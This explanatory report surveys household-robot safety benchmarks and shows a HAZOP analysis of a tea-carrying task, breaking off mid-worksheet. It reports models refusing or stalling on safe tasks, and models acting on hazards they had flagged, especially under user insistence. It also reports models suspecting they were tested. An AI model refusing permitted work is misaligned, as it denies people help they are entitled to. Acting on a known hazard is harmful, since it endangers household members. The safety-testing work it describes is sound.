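# Using industrial hazard identification methods to test the safety of household robots

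## Why the choice of test scenarios matters for household robots

Household robots do chores in private homes, such as cleaning, tidying, fetching and carrying. Robot vacuum cleaners have done one of these chores for years, but newer robots take spoken instructions and rely on large AI models, much like those behind chatbots, to work out what to do. Safety testers put such a robot in real or simulated situations and check whether anything dangerous happens, so the result depends heavily on which situations they choose. A robot can pass a hundred tests involving knives and stoves and still hand scalding tea to a toddler if no one thought to test for that.

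Most current tests use situations that researchers thought of or that a language model suggested. Chemical plants have long used procedures such as HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a design part by part with a fixed set of prompt words and works out what could go wrong at each point. Robotics researchers have started to borrow such procedures, but they don't yet know how much better the resulting tests are, or whether a robot that passes them will notice a danger that nobody wrote down.

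### From a spoken instruction to a moving arm

An *embodied agent* is an AI system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them through a body, real or simulated. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on these systems, describes an embodied agent as a closed loop of perception, reasoning and action. The agent senses the scene, works out a response, moves, and then senses the scene that its movement has changed.

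When someone tells a household robot to "bring a cup of hot tea to the person in the armchair", speech software turns the sound into text and a camera supplies a picture of the room. The text and picture, usually with a list of movements the robot can make, go to a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes images and text and produces text. The VLM then writes a plan, which might be to find the tea, grasp the cup, lift it, carry it out of the kitchen, go round the coffee table, stop at the armchair, hold out the cup, and let go once the person has it. Other software turns each step into motor commands. New camera images keep arriving, so the model can revise the plan if someone has moved the table. Older robots followed a program that an engineer had written in advance. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that newer ones interpret the room they are in and make up the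 plan on the spot.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes the same image and instruction and directly produces the movements, as a stream of numbers for the joints and the gripper. Many robots use a VLM to plan and a VLA to carry out each step. Google DeepMind develops both kinds. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model for planning, which understands video and orchestrates tools, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the company's most capable VLA.

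Someone testing a VLM planner can read a step such as "let go of the cup" before the robot moves. The tester doesn't even need a robot, because a photograph of the room and the instruction are enough to get a plan. A VLA that produces only movements gives the tester no written plan to read, so the tester has to run it in a simulator or a room and watch.

The two levels also fail differently. A robot may flawlessly carry out a bad plan, such as bringing tea to someone who is asleep, or it may have a sensible plan but open its fingers half a second early. A test that checks only the plan will miss the early release. Feng and colleagues note that physical dynamics can amplify an error before the system corrects it, and a cup dropped from a metre reaches the floor in under half a second.

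### Home robots in late 2026

Companies now promise household robots that can do tasks much like fetching a drink. The robotics company 1X took preorders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Merritt's (2026) *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. The Robot Report said Neo would fetch items from its first day, with a remote human operator guiding it through chores it does not yet know. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Robots from its new factory went to internal testing first. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* judged that no manufacturer had yet shown that a general-purpose robot can handle the variety of a private home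 well enough for people to pay those prices.

Some humanoid robots already work in homes, with a lot of help. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began offering a cleaning service at $30 an hour in July 2026. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that the pilot would cover up to 1,000 households and that each robot cost $50,000 to make. The company's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, though he thought vacuuming was going well and wiping a counter was doable. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, was doubtful about even these tasks and said that picking objects up off the floor is still a challenge. In December, a person at a central location still operated each robot and decided when to let it do a task alone,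 according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026). A company in Wuhan, China, announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, to start in the third quarter of the year, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026).

While a remote operator steers a household robot, the operator can notice a child on the rug. Once the operator hands a task over to the model, the model has to detect the child, so a good safety record from months of human steering is weak evidence of how safe the robot will be afterwards.

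Robots' physical abilities have improved faster than their reliability. In Beijing in 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, but Barez adds that it ran in its own lane on a pre-mapped track, with a support crew behind it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reported progress on whole-body control and fine dexterity. Neo's hands have touch sensing and force control, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) found that reliable autonomy for everyday chores was still missing.

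*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calls the more versatile AI robots "glitchy" and notes that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, a calculation that worries roboticists. Similarly, if each of the eight steps of making tea succeeds 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 92% of the time, so something goes wrong with roughly one cup in thirteen. Most of those failures will be minor, such as a missed grasp and a second try, but safety testing is meant to find the ones that hurt somebody.

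The number of robots to test will grow. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and give a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, though these figures cover all uses, not just homes. They also quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Three years earlier, he would have said this would probably not happen in his lifetime.

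### What a safety test consists of

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and *harm* is the injury or damage itself. In the tea task, a full cup of near-boiling tea above someone's lap is a hazard, and a scald on the thigh is the harm. Hazards often occur without causing harm. For example, the robot may carry the cup over the lap twenty times without spilling a drop. A tester who counts only scalds would call all twenty runs safe and miss the hazard until someone was scalded.

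A *scenario* is a concrete situation for a test, made up of a scene, an instruction and the events that follow. For example, an eighty-year-old woman sits in an armchair with a blanket over her knees, and a full mug stands on the kitchen counter. She asks for her tea, and the dog gets up from the rug just as the robot comes past. "The robot carries tea" would be too vague, but testers can build this scenario in a simulator and run it again with a different robot.

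The *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a run was safe, and it is hard to write. If the simulator does not model liquids, the tester needs an indirect check for spills, such as "the cup never tilts more than 20 degrees". A robot that jerks a brim-full cup sideways while keeping it upright would pass under that rule, even though it would have soaked the blanket. An oracle that only checks for spills at the end of the run would also pass a robot that leaves the mug on the soft arm of the chair. To catch this, the oracle needs to check whether the mug stands on something flat and firm.

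*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of possibilities that a test suite exercises. A coverage percentage is meaningless unless the reader knows which set it refers to. Suppose a home has four kinds of floor (carpet, wood, dry tile and wet tile) and five people who might sit in the armchair. A suite that runs the tea task on the first three floors, always with the same healthy adult in the chair, covers 75% of the floors and 20% of the people. If the manufacturer advertises "75% coverage" without adding "of floor types", buyers can't tell that the suite included only one of the five people.

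### Why homes are hard to enumerate

Engineers could manage much of the risk from a factory robot arm without listing everything that might happen. Barez describes industrial safety standards as assuming that engineers could map the arm's path and then bound the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Self-driving cars have no cage, but they drive on mapped roads with traffic laws and signals. A kitchen has no equivalent of any of these. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes homes as cluttered, unpredictable places where automation has struggled before.

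Household robots are hard to test partly because of the instructions they receive. A factory robot has a menu of programs, but a household robot has to handle requests such as "bring her the tea", "the same as yesterday" and "get that off the table before Sam comes in". Nobody can list everything people will say to it. Feng and colleagues observe that an instruction with no explicitly harmful language can still lead to hazardous physical actions. For example, a filter that looks for harmful words would not flag "bring a cup of hot tea to the person in the armchair".

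The objects and the people also change from home to home and from one hour to the next. As an invented example, suppose a tester varies five factors for a single instruction: 5 kinds of container for the tea, 6 people in the armchair, 10 objects lying on the route, 4 positions for the person's hands, and 5 events along the way, such as the dog getting up or the phone ringing. That gives 5 × 6 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 6,000 scenarios, of which a suite of 60 would cover 1%. A simulator could probably run all 6,000, but it could not add factors the tester left out. None of the scenarios would include a wet floor or an oxygen tube across the armrest.

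Whether a robot's movement causes harm also depends on the context. In Barez's example of a robot pouring from a kettle, the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. So a tester cannot sort movements into safe and unsafe ones and check only the unsafe ones. Barez contrasts this with chatbots, which should refuse a bomb recipe whoever asks. The contrast is slightly overstated, since plenty of questions to a chatbot are harmless from one person and worrying from another, but the point holds for physical movements. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues likewise call for layered safeguards that take context into account in *Beyond alignment* (2026).

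Even with protections that work whatever the AI model does, someone still has to work out which situations near a person are dangerous and test them. Barez proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. Both would help against a heavy arm swinging near a face, but they have limits in the tea task. A robot cannot hand someone a cup without reaching into the space around that person, so the zone has to open just when a scald is most likely. If the robot brakes hard while holding a full cup, it may cause a spill.

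### Covering hazards and recognising them

A systematic method might improve robot safety testing by producing a test suite that covers more hazards than a hand-written list does. This broader coverage would be a property of the suite, whichever robot was tested. It is easy to confuse with a robot's ability to recognise hazards that are on no list, but the two are independent.

Suppose a team analyses the tea task part by part and finds sixty distinct hazards, where an afternoon of brainstorming had found twenty. The larger test suite is clearly better, but if the manufacturer trains its robot on all sixty hazards until it passes every test, the robot can learn to handle those cases without learning to serve tea safely in others. It might then put a hot cup into the open hand of someone who has dozed off in an armchair, and let go, because that situation was not among the sixty.

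Suppose that another team has only five scenarios, all about tripping on the way from the kitchen. Its robot meets the same sleeping person, stops, and sets the cup down on the side table. It has recognised a hazard that nobody had listed. The five tests could not have shown this ability, because a robot without it would have got the same score.

Comparing two ways of building test suites requires the same task, similar effort on both sides and a count of the distinct hazards found with each. Testing whether a robot recognises unlisted hazards requires different evidence. It requires *held-out hazards*, which the developers kept out of the robot's training data, prompts and safety rules, and harmless scenes that look much like the dangerous ones. Without the harmless scenes, a robot that refused to carry any hot drinks would get a perfect score, even though it would raise a *false alarm*,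 treating a safe situation as hazardous, whenever a fully alert person asked for tea.

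## How current robot safety tests choose their hazards, and what they find

Researchers compare the AI models that run robots by using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Builders of benchmarks for household robots have chosen hazards by thinking of them themselves, asking a language model for them, or taking them from accident reports and safety guidance. Many have combined these approaches.

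### Where the hazards come from

The shortest hazard lists come from researchers' own ideas and from each other's papers. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen, and adapted six of the eleven from earlier studies. In each task, the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the scene. In one, somebody clearing a cutting board asks the robot to move the knife, and the only free place for it is a child's toy box. In another, a cotton curtain hangs a few centimetres above the candle the robot has to light.

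A short list of hazards can still produce a very large number of test cases. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) lists 41 causes of hazards, drawn from earlier work, brainstorming and a language model's suggestions. Each entry names an action, the objects involved and the properties that make the action dangerous. For example, wiping a stove burner with a cloth is safe when the burner is cold but a fire hazard when it is hot. From these 41 causes, a program generated 732,370 pairs of an action and a scene by changing properties such as temperature in 181 simulated household scenes. The team then selected 1,000 varied pairs.

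Larger benchmarks often start from categories. *SafeAgentBench* (2024), an early benchmark for the safety of robot planners, has 750 tasks covering ten types of hazard. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025), Son, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the scenarios for their benchmark, EMBODYGUARD. They asked for about 2,000 malicious scenarios, in which someone orders the robot to do harm, and about 2,000 situational ones, in which an ordinary request has a hidden danger, such as toasting a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper. A program discarded scenarios that had no workable plan, leaving about 1,400. Two human reviewers then removed those that made no sense, such as one with a "slippery apple", leaving 541 malicious and 402 situational scenarios. The filtering could not add hazards that GPT-4o had not proposed.

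In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew up safety principles before creating scenarios. They had GPT-4o extract principles from a collection of household scenes and consulted national and international safety frameworks to arrive at 30 principles in ten categories. One principle is that nothing flammable should be near a burner when someone turns it on. GPT-4o then looked for hazards in existing household tasks, and the team created more by adding objects, such as a bottle of oil on the stove. This produced 161 scenarios with 388 risks. The method is more systematic than brainstorming because anyone can check that each principle has a scenario, but it would probably miss a hazard that breaks none of the 30 principles.

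For *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) listed options for the robot's body, the camera's viewpoint, the surroundings, the kind of risk, the type of task and the correct response. GPT-5.6 combined the options in set proportions and expanded each combination into a scenario, and a video generator turned the scenarios into footage. After human review, the benchmark had 1,092 snapshot tasks, which show the model being tested one image, and 540 trajectory tasks, which show it two to eight frames in order. The scenes include homes, workplaces, clinics and public spaces. Combining options produces scenarios that a person writing them one at a time might miss, but the researchers still had to think of the options.

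Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICAT* that a language model left to invent hazards freely produces causes that sound plausible but violate engineering common sense, or reduces a chain of small failures to a single event. They therefore collected accident reports and safety guidance and stored each hazard as a record of its trigger, the resulting harm, how to prevent it and the source document. A language model then writes each test case using the five records most similar to the chosen setting, and has to keep to the mechanisms they describe. The benchmark has 909 cases, 273 of them set in homes.

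ICAT (Incident-Case-Grounded Adaptive Testing) draws only 42 of its 350 records from accident reports and the other 308 from standards and guidance. To turn advice into a test, the method reverses it, so a warning against putting frozen food into hot oil becomes a scenario in which the robot does that. Lai and colleagues used guidance because accident reports are sparse and miss common mishaps that people seldom report. Household robots are also too new to have much of an accident history, so the reports mostly describe human mistakes rather than robot failures, such as a robot stopping with a pan in mid-air when its battery runs out.

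| Benchmark | Source of the hazards | Size | How runs are judged | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SafeAgentBench* | Ten types of hazard | 750 tasks | Simulator and language model | Best system completed 69% of safe tasks and refused 5% of hazardous ones |
| EMBODYGUARD, Son and colleagues | GPT-4o, then filtering by a program and by people | 541 malicious and 402 situational scenarios | A program checks the order and effect of each step | Best model made safe, working plans for 44.75% of situational scenarios |
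| IS-Bench, Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o and safety frameworks | 161 scenarios, 388 risks | Simulator checks conditions before or after risky steps | GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks, but only 33.8% safely |
| CAPSafe, Farag and colleagues | Earlier work, brainstorming, language model | 41 hazard causes, 1,000 single actions, 243 planning tasks | Text simulator checks each step and the final state | Gemini 3 Pro spotted 99.2% of unsafe actions; at best, 78.2% of its plans were safe and successful |
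| ICAT, Lai and colleagues | Safety guidance and some accident reports | 909 cases | Three people score each video | Best system showed the full course of the accident in 13.3% of cases |
| EmbodiSafety, Cui and colleagues | Researchers' menus, combined by GPT-5.6 | 1,092 snapshot and 540 trajectory tasks | A vision-language model compares answers with a reference | Claude Opus 5.5 was fully correct on 56.1% of snapshots and 61.5% of trajectories |

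Unlike the others in the table, ICAT tests video generators, which robotics researchers have begun to use as simulators. Given a picture and an action, a generator produces a video of what happens next. Lai and colleagues checked whether the video kept the dangerous starting conditions, showed the risky action and ended in the right kind of harm at the right severity. Four of the six systems never got the whole sequence right, even when judged on the best of eight videos for each case. In a typical failure, the video shows frozen food going into hot oil and cooking normally, so a tester who relied on it would pass a robot whose action would start a kitchen fire.

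The low scores may partly reflect the companies' content filters. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 42% of requests, and Google's Veo 3.1, which scored best, automatically rewrites prompts. Filters might keep a generator from showing burning oil even if it could depict it accurately. The reason makes little difference to someone who wants to use the product as a simulator.

### How uneven the lists are

Son and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each scenario in EMBODYGUARD with a type of hazard and a victim (property, a person, an animal or the robot itself). The table below adds together their published counts for malicious and situational scenarios and shows nine types of hazard.

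| Type of hazard | Harm to property | Harm to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakage or dropping | 311 | 2 |
| Fire | 223 | 2 |
| Electric shock | 124 | 7 |
| Spills | 120 | 44 |
| Dangerous heat | 39 | 0 |
| Poisoning | 13 | 34 |
| Sharp objects | 13 | 16 |
| Falling objects | 9 | 2 |
| Slips | 8 | 6 |

These figures are useful only as proportions, because the full counts add up to 1,011 malicious and 575 situational entries, far more than the benchmark's 541 and 402 scenarios. Some scenarios may have received several labels, or the count may include scenarios that the reviewers later removed. The labels are also rough, since some entries list poisoning as a hazard to property. Still, about 84% of all entries concern property and 7% concern people, an imbalance too large to be explained by labelling errors. No entry has a person exposed to dangerous heat, although the benchmark's categories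 include that hazard. A robot spilling scalding tea on someone's lap would belong in that category, but GPT-4o may have labelled such cases as spills.

An average score does not show this imbalance. People are the victims in 13 of the 1,011 malicious entries. If the final scenarios have the same proportions, a model could obey every order to hurt a person and its refusal score would drop by just over one percentage point.

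The imbalance probably comes from the starting material. Son and colleagues had GPT-4o vary scenarios based on the objects and actions in BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household chores that mostly involve moving things around. GPT-4o may also have tended not to write orders to hurt people.

CAPSafe has a similar gap. Of the 41 hazard causes in its published list, 13 are electrical, ten involve fire, nine involve hygiene, five involve damage to objects and four involve injury. Six of the 41 are versions of metal in a microwave, which differ in whether the robot puts the metal in or switches the oven on, and in how many dishes the metal is inside. The four injury causes are a sharp object left on the floor or a seat, a bar of soap on the floor, liquid soap on the floor, and an open drawer or door. Four is an undercount, since a fire can also injure people, but the benchmark cannot test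 any hazard that depends on where a person is, because its object list includes no people.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in IS-Bench: the simulated home changes only when the robot does something, so a toddler can't wander into the kitchen halfway through a task. All three benchmarks started from simulated homes where little happens apart from the robot's own actions, and they mostly include hazards that such homes can contain.

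Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks for AI agents, including software agents, and found that benchmarks often test risks less deeply than the number they cover suggests. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement was to be expected because the four benchmarks tested different kinds of risk, but a model's top place on one is poor evidence that it will handle the hazards in another safely.

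### Harmful orders and harmless requests

Early robot planners rarely refused hazardous tasks. In *SafeAgentBench*, the best of eight systems completed 69% of the safe tasks but refused only 5% of the hazardous ones. Using a stronger language model improved the plans but made little difference to safety awareness.

The leading models now refuse harmful orders much more reliably, at least on newer benchmarks. In EmbodiSafety, a model can carry out a request, carry it out with safety conditions, refuse it or ask for missing information. In trajectory tasks, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a human. Cui and colleagues tested six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of them agreed to more than 2.5% of the harmful requests. The contrast with the SafeAgentBench result is large, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so it doesn't measure progress on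 the same test.

Smaller models did much worse. RoboBrain 2.0-7B, an open model designed for robots, complied with 83.5% of the harmful requests in trajectory tasks. A manufacturer that wants the AI to run on the robot itself may need a model of about that size, so good scores from the largest models are weak evidence that such a robot is safe.

The larger models also raised many false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest overall score on both kinds of task, failed to simply go ahead in 49.2% of the snapshot tasks where it should have. Some of these errors would do little harm, such as an unnecessary promise to carry the cup slowly. Others would be a nuisance, and an owner who has to answer a safety question before every cup of tea may well try to switch the questions off.

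Ordinary requests with a hidden hazard remain harder for models than openly harmful ones. In EMBODYGUARD, twelve of the thirteen models refused between 82.8% and 99.1% of the malicious commands, but the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe and working plan for only 44.75% of the situational scenarios. This contrast is less stark than it appears, partly because the refusal test's prompt told models to sort commands into safe and unsafe ones and gave examples, so they did not have to recognize on their own that safety was at issue. In addition, about 12 percentage points of o1's failures were errors in the formal language that the test required for plans. The largest group of failures, 34 points, were missing steps, such as removing the wrapper from a sandwich.

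### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

Farag and colleagues built CAPSafe to compare how well a model judges the safety of single actions with how safe its own plans are. In the first part, the model is given a scene and one action, and judges whether the action is safe. In the second, it is given a scene with about twelve possible hazards and writes a complete plan for a chore, such as making coffee or microwaving a potato. A simulator then carries out the plan and checks for hazards before each step and at the end. The model gets a full written description of the scene in both parts, so errors in visual perception can't explain a difference between the results.

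| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Hazard-free plans, no safety advice | Hazard-free plans, with advice and self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 37.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 31.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 28.0% | 50.8% |

The first two columns are not directly comparable, because a plan has many chances to go wrong. If a model caught each hazard 97.4% of the time, as GPT-5 mini did with single actions, and its misses were independent, it would get past all twelve hazards in a scene about 73% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so only 30% of the time when the prompt didn't mention safety, so repeated chances to fail explain only part of the drop. With examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a request to check its own plan for hazards, it reached 70%, close to the estimate. The models seem to have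 much more knowledge of household safety than they use when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

That estimate makes the models look somewhat safer than they are, because a plan does not run into every hazard in the scene. When Farag and colleagues looked at the hazards that plans did run into, they found that the models left 57% of them unresolved on average, even with all the advice and self-review. Gemini 3 Pro resolved about 70%, compared with the 99.2% it recognised when asked about one action at a time. Not all of these failures would hurt anyone, since the benchmark counts a cabinet left open at the end of a task as a hazard. In most of Gemini's unsafe runs, the only problem was the state in which it left the kitchen.

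IS-Bench gives the model pictures of a simulated home and lets it choose one action at a time. When Lu and colleagues gave the models no safety instruction beyond telling them to consider possible hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks, but only 33.8% without breaking a safety condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completion, at 42.5%. Both models are now old. Failures were concentrated in precautions needed before a risky step. GPT-4o met only 16.7% of these conditions, such as moving oil away from the stove, compared with 81.5% of those that apply afterwards, such as turning the stove off.

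Lu and colleagues attribute most of this to models failing to notice the hazards. When they gave GPT-4o the exact safety conditions for each task, it met 91.2% of them, and the share of tasks it completed safely doubled to 67.5%. The model could carry out the precautions but had not thought of them. It identified only 53.3% of the risks when asked to name them before planning.

Yet GPT-4o met 61.5% of the conditions overall, more than the share it could name. It probably turned the stove off because recipes end that way, not because it recognised a fire risk. A robot can therefore avoid a hazard without recognising it. A robot that always puts tea on the side table will never scald a sleeping person's hand, but a tester can't learn from its good record whether it can detect that someone is asleep.

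Other models recognise the hazard and go ahead anyway. Alt gave six current models the same eleven tasks in several forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to direct control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. The change was clearest in the toy-box task, where the models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer and in 69 of 120 when they worked step by step.

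The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% unsafe in chat to 80% with the arm. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. So a model won't necessarily act less safely with the arm than it answers in chat, but a tester can't rule that out by asking it questions.

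*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer case with GPT-4o mini, a small older model. In 100 runs of a cutting task near a person, the model identified the danger to the person every time, but it never asked for help and ended every run in an unsafe state. Current models still have a milder version of this problem. Cui and colleagues examined trajectory tasks that called for safety conditions. In those where GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response and explained the risk correctly, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time.

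A test should score hazard recognition and avoidance separately because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If a robot hands hot tea to a sleeping person because it took the person to be awake, it needs better perception or a habit of checking. If it wrote "the person appears to be asleep" and let go of the cup anyway, better perception won't help, but different training or a separate safeguard that blocks the release might. Engineers can't distinguish these failures from a score that records only whether the person was scalded.

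Tests need a third score for task completion, because a robot can become safer by doing less. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the risks before acting, it met more of the safety conditions, but its task success fell from 81.3% to 53.8% and its safe success stayed at 33.8%. Cui and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 40,000 safety examples. The model stopped accepting harmful requests, and its share of fully correct answers on trajectory tasks rose from 7.6% to 24.6%, but it also failed to go ahead with 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 10.5%.

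Test results also depend on when the checker looks for hazards. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, a checker that inspects only the final scene will pass the run. Robots that do well on the final scene do not always do well along the way. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) scored the two separately and found substantial differences between them across models.

### What hand-listing does well

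Listing hazards by hand takes little work. Alt, working alone with eleven tasks, showed that a model's behaviour in chat does not predict its behaviour when it controls a robot arm. The comparison required the same hazards in every setting and a harmless version of each task, such as a wooden spoon in place of a knife, but not a complete list of hazards. The unsafe rate was higher with the arm than in chat in all eleven tasks, so the finding does not depend on one odd scenario. However, eleven tasks were too few to show reliably which of the steps between chat and the arm caused most of the increase.

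People are also good at writing realistic situations. Alt worded the requests the way a busy relative would and surrounded the hazard with ordinary household notes and earlier chores, partly because models in early versions of the test often suspected they were being tested. A parent would immediately think of details such as a toy box being the only free surface. Combining objects and actions mechanically can produce thousands of scenes that no family will ever see, which someone then has to sort through.

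A hand-made list is also quick to extend. If a household robot melts a plastic bowl on a hot stove, a tester can write that scenario the same day, without first repeating an analysis of the whole robot. In a benchmark like CAPSafe, the tester adds one entry with an action, some objects and their properties, and the program creates versions of it in every suitable scene.

It is hard to know when to stop brainstorming hazards. Farag and colleagues say that their list of 41 hazards may omit rare ones from uncommon situations, but the number missing can't be estimated from that count, because it is not a share of any defined set. If a team brainstorms further and finds nothing new, the list may be nearly complete, or the team may have run out of ideas.

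## How a HAZOP study works, and how it has been adapted to robots

A HAZOP study ends when the team has combined every part of the design with every prompt word on its list, whereas a brainstorm has no clear end. The team may still miss hazards, but anyone who reads the worksheet can see which questions the team asked.

### Origins in the chemical industry

Chemical companies began building much larger plants in the early 1960s, and some of these plants worked badly. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes two at the British company ICI. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned the other within six months of startup. In 1964, ICI engineers adapted method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job, to examine the design of a new phenol plant. They tried the full method on a boiler plant in 1968, and an industry association published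 a guide to it in 1977.

The method spread to offshore oil and gas in the late 1970s. In 1984, a team studying the design of the Clyde platform in the North Sea used the prompt "as well as" and realised that a device for venting gas during drilling was unreliable and would erode at its bends. The platform got a simpler version.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, in 2001. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), explains how to prepare a study, run the sessions, document them and follow up the results. The standard covers how to examine a design but not how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow it and still build an unsafe plant. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the first edition, describes HAZOP as a supplement to codes of practice,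 not a substitute for them.

### The procedure

The team first divides the design into *nodes*, sections small enough to discuss one at a time. In a chemical plant, a node might be the pipe between a tank and a reactor. BSI notes that a node can also be one step in a sequence, and this kind of node is more useful for a robot doing a chore. The UK Ministry of Defence lists procedures and sequential operations among HAZOP's main uses. A chore such as making tea is like a small batch process, in which one operation follows another. Crawley says that each step of a batch process needs its own analysis, and that teams in the 1980s missed problems by treating batches like a continuous flow.

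For each node, the team states the *design intent*, the behaviour that the designer wants. The intent for carrying tea might be that the mug travels upright, at walking pace or slower, along a clear route to the armchair. Without a stated intent, the team can't tell what counts as a deviation. For example, one metre per second is too fast only if the intent sets a speed limit below that.

Next, the team lists *parameters*, the properties of the node that can vary, such as the flow, pressure and temperature in a pipe. It then combines each parameter with each *guide word*, which suggests a kind of deviation. For example, "more" with "temperature" gives "temperature too high", and "reverse" with "flow" gives "liquid flowing backwards".

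IEC 61882 has seven basic guide words and four more for time and order.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example from the tea task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | None of the intention happens | The robot never lets go of the mug |
| More | Too much of a quantity | The tea reaches the rim |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | The tea is lukewarm |
| As well as | The intention happens, and so does something else | The robot lifts the mug and drags the tablecloth along with it |
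| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | The robot sets the mug down with half its base over the table edge |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intention happens | The robot pulls the mug back as the person takes hold |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | The robot gives the tea to the child on the rug |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The robot offers the tea a minute after pouring it |
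| Late | Too late by the clock | The tea arrives when the person has fallen asleep |
| Before | Too soon in the order of steps | The robot lets go before the person takes hold |
| After | Too late in the order of steps | The robot checks for a clear route after setting off |

For every deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what the consequences would be, which safeguards already exist, and whether action is needed. A recorder writes the answers on a worksheet. The recorder also notes any solutions that come up, though according to BSI, working them out is not a main aim of the session.

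The team has to rely on its own knowledge to answer the questions that the guide words raise. A team considering "release, early" will identify the risk of a scald only if someone knows that an elderly person may touch a mug for a second or two before closing a hand around it. The standard therefore calls for specialists from several disciplines and an experienced leader. A team analysing a household robot would need roboticists and, I think, someone who has looked after a toddler or a frail parent.

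A study also depends heavily on its leader. Crawley wants the leader to draw out discussion without supplying answers, even when the same problem has come up in an earlier study, and to notice signs of silent disagreement, such as a raised eyebrow. Fatigue can set in within five minutes, and Crawley advises stopping at once when it does, even halfway through a node. Team members may also struggle to see the faults in their own designs, one of several weaknesses that Elhosary (2024) lists. Training, a standard worksheet and reading accident records beforehand all help, but two teams can still fill in the same worksheet quite differently.

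### The tea task in 220 cells

Suppose a team divides the tea task into four steps: fill the mug, carry it, offer it and release it. The team chooses five parameters: amount, temperature, speed, place and recipient. With eleven guide words, the worksheet has 4 × 5 × 11 = 220 cells.

The robot should fill the mug to two centimetres below the rim and carry it upright to the armchair at walking pace. It should offer the tea to the person who asked, once the tea has cooled to 60°C, and let go when that person has a firm hold. To detect the hold, the robot measures the weight on its fingers and opens them when the weight falls below 500 grams. Eight of the cells might look like this:

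| Step, parameter, guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill, amount, more | Tea reaches the rim | Camera misjudges the level in a dark mug | Tea spills on the way | Time limit on pouring | Weigh the mug after pouring |
| Carry, speed, more | Robot exceeds walking pace | It makes up time after a detour | Tea slops out at the next turn | General speed limit | Set a lower limit for open drinks |
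| Carry, temperature, reverse | None, because "reverse temperature" has no meaning | – | – | – | – |
| Carry, place, part of | Robot stops halfway with the mug | Battery runs out | Hot tea stays within a toddler's reach | Low-battery warning | Check the charge before filling the mug |
| Offer, temperature, early | Robot offers the tea before it has cooled | Robot relies on a timer, and the mug holds heat well | Burnt mouth, or a worse scald from a spill | None | Measure the temperature |
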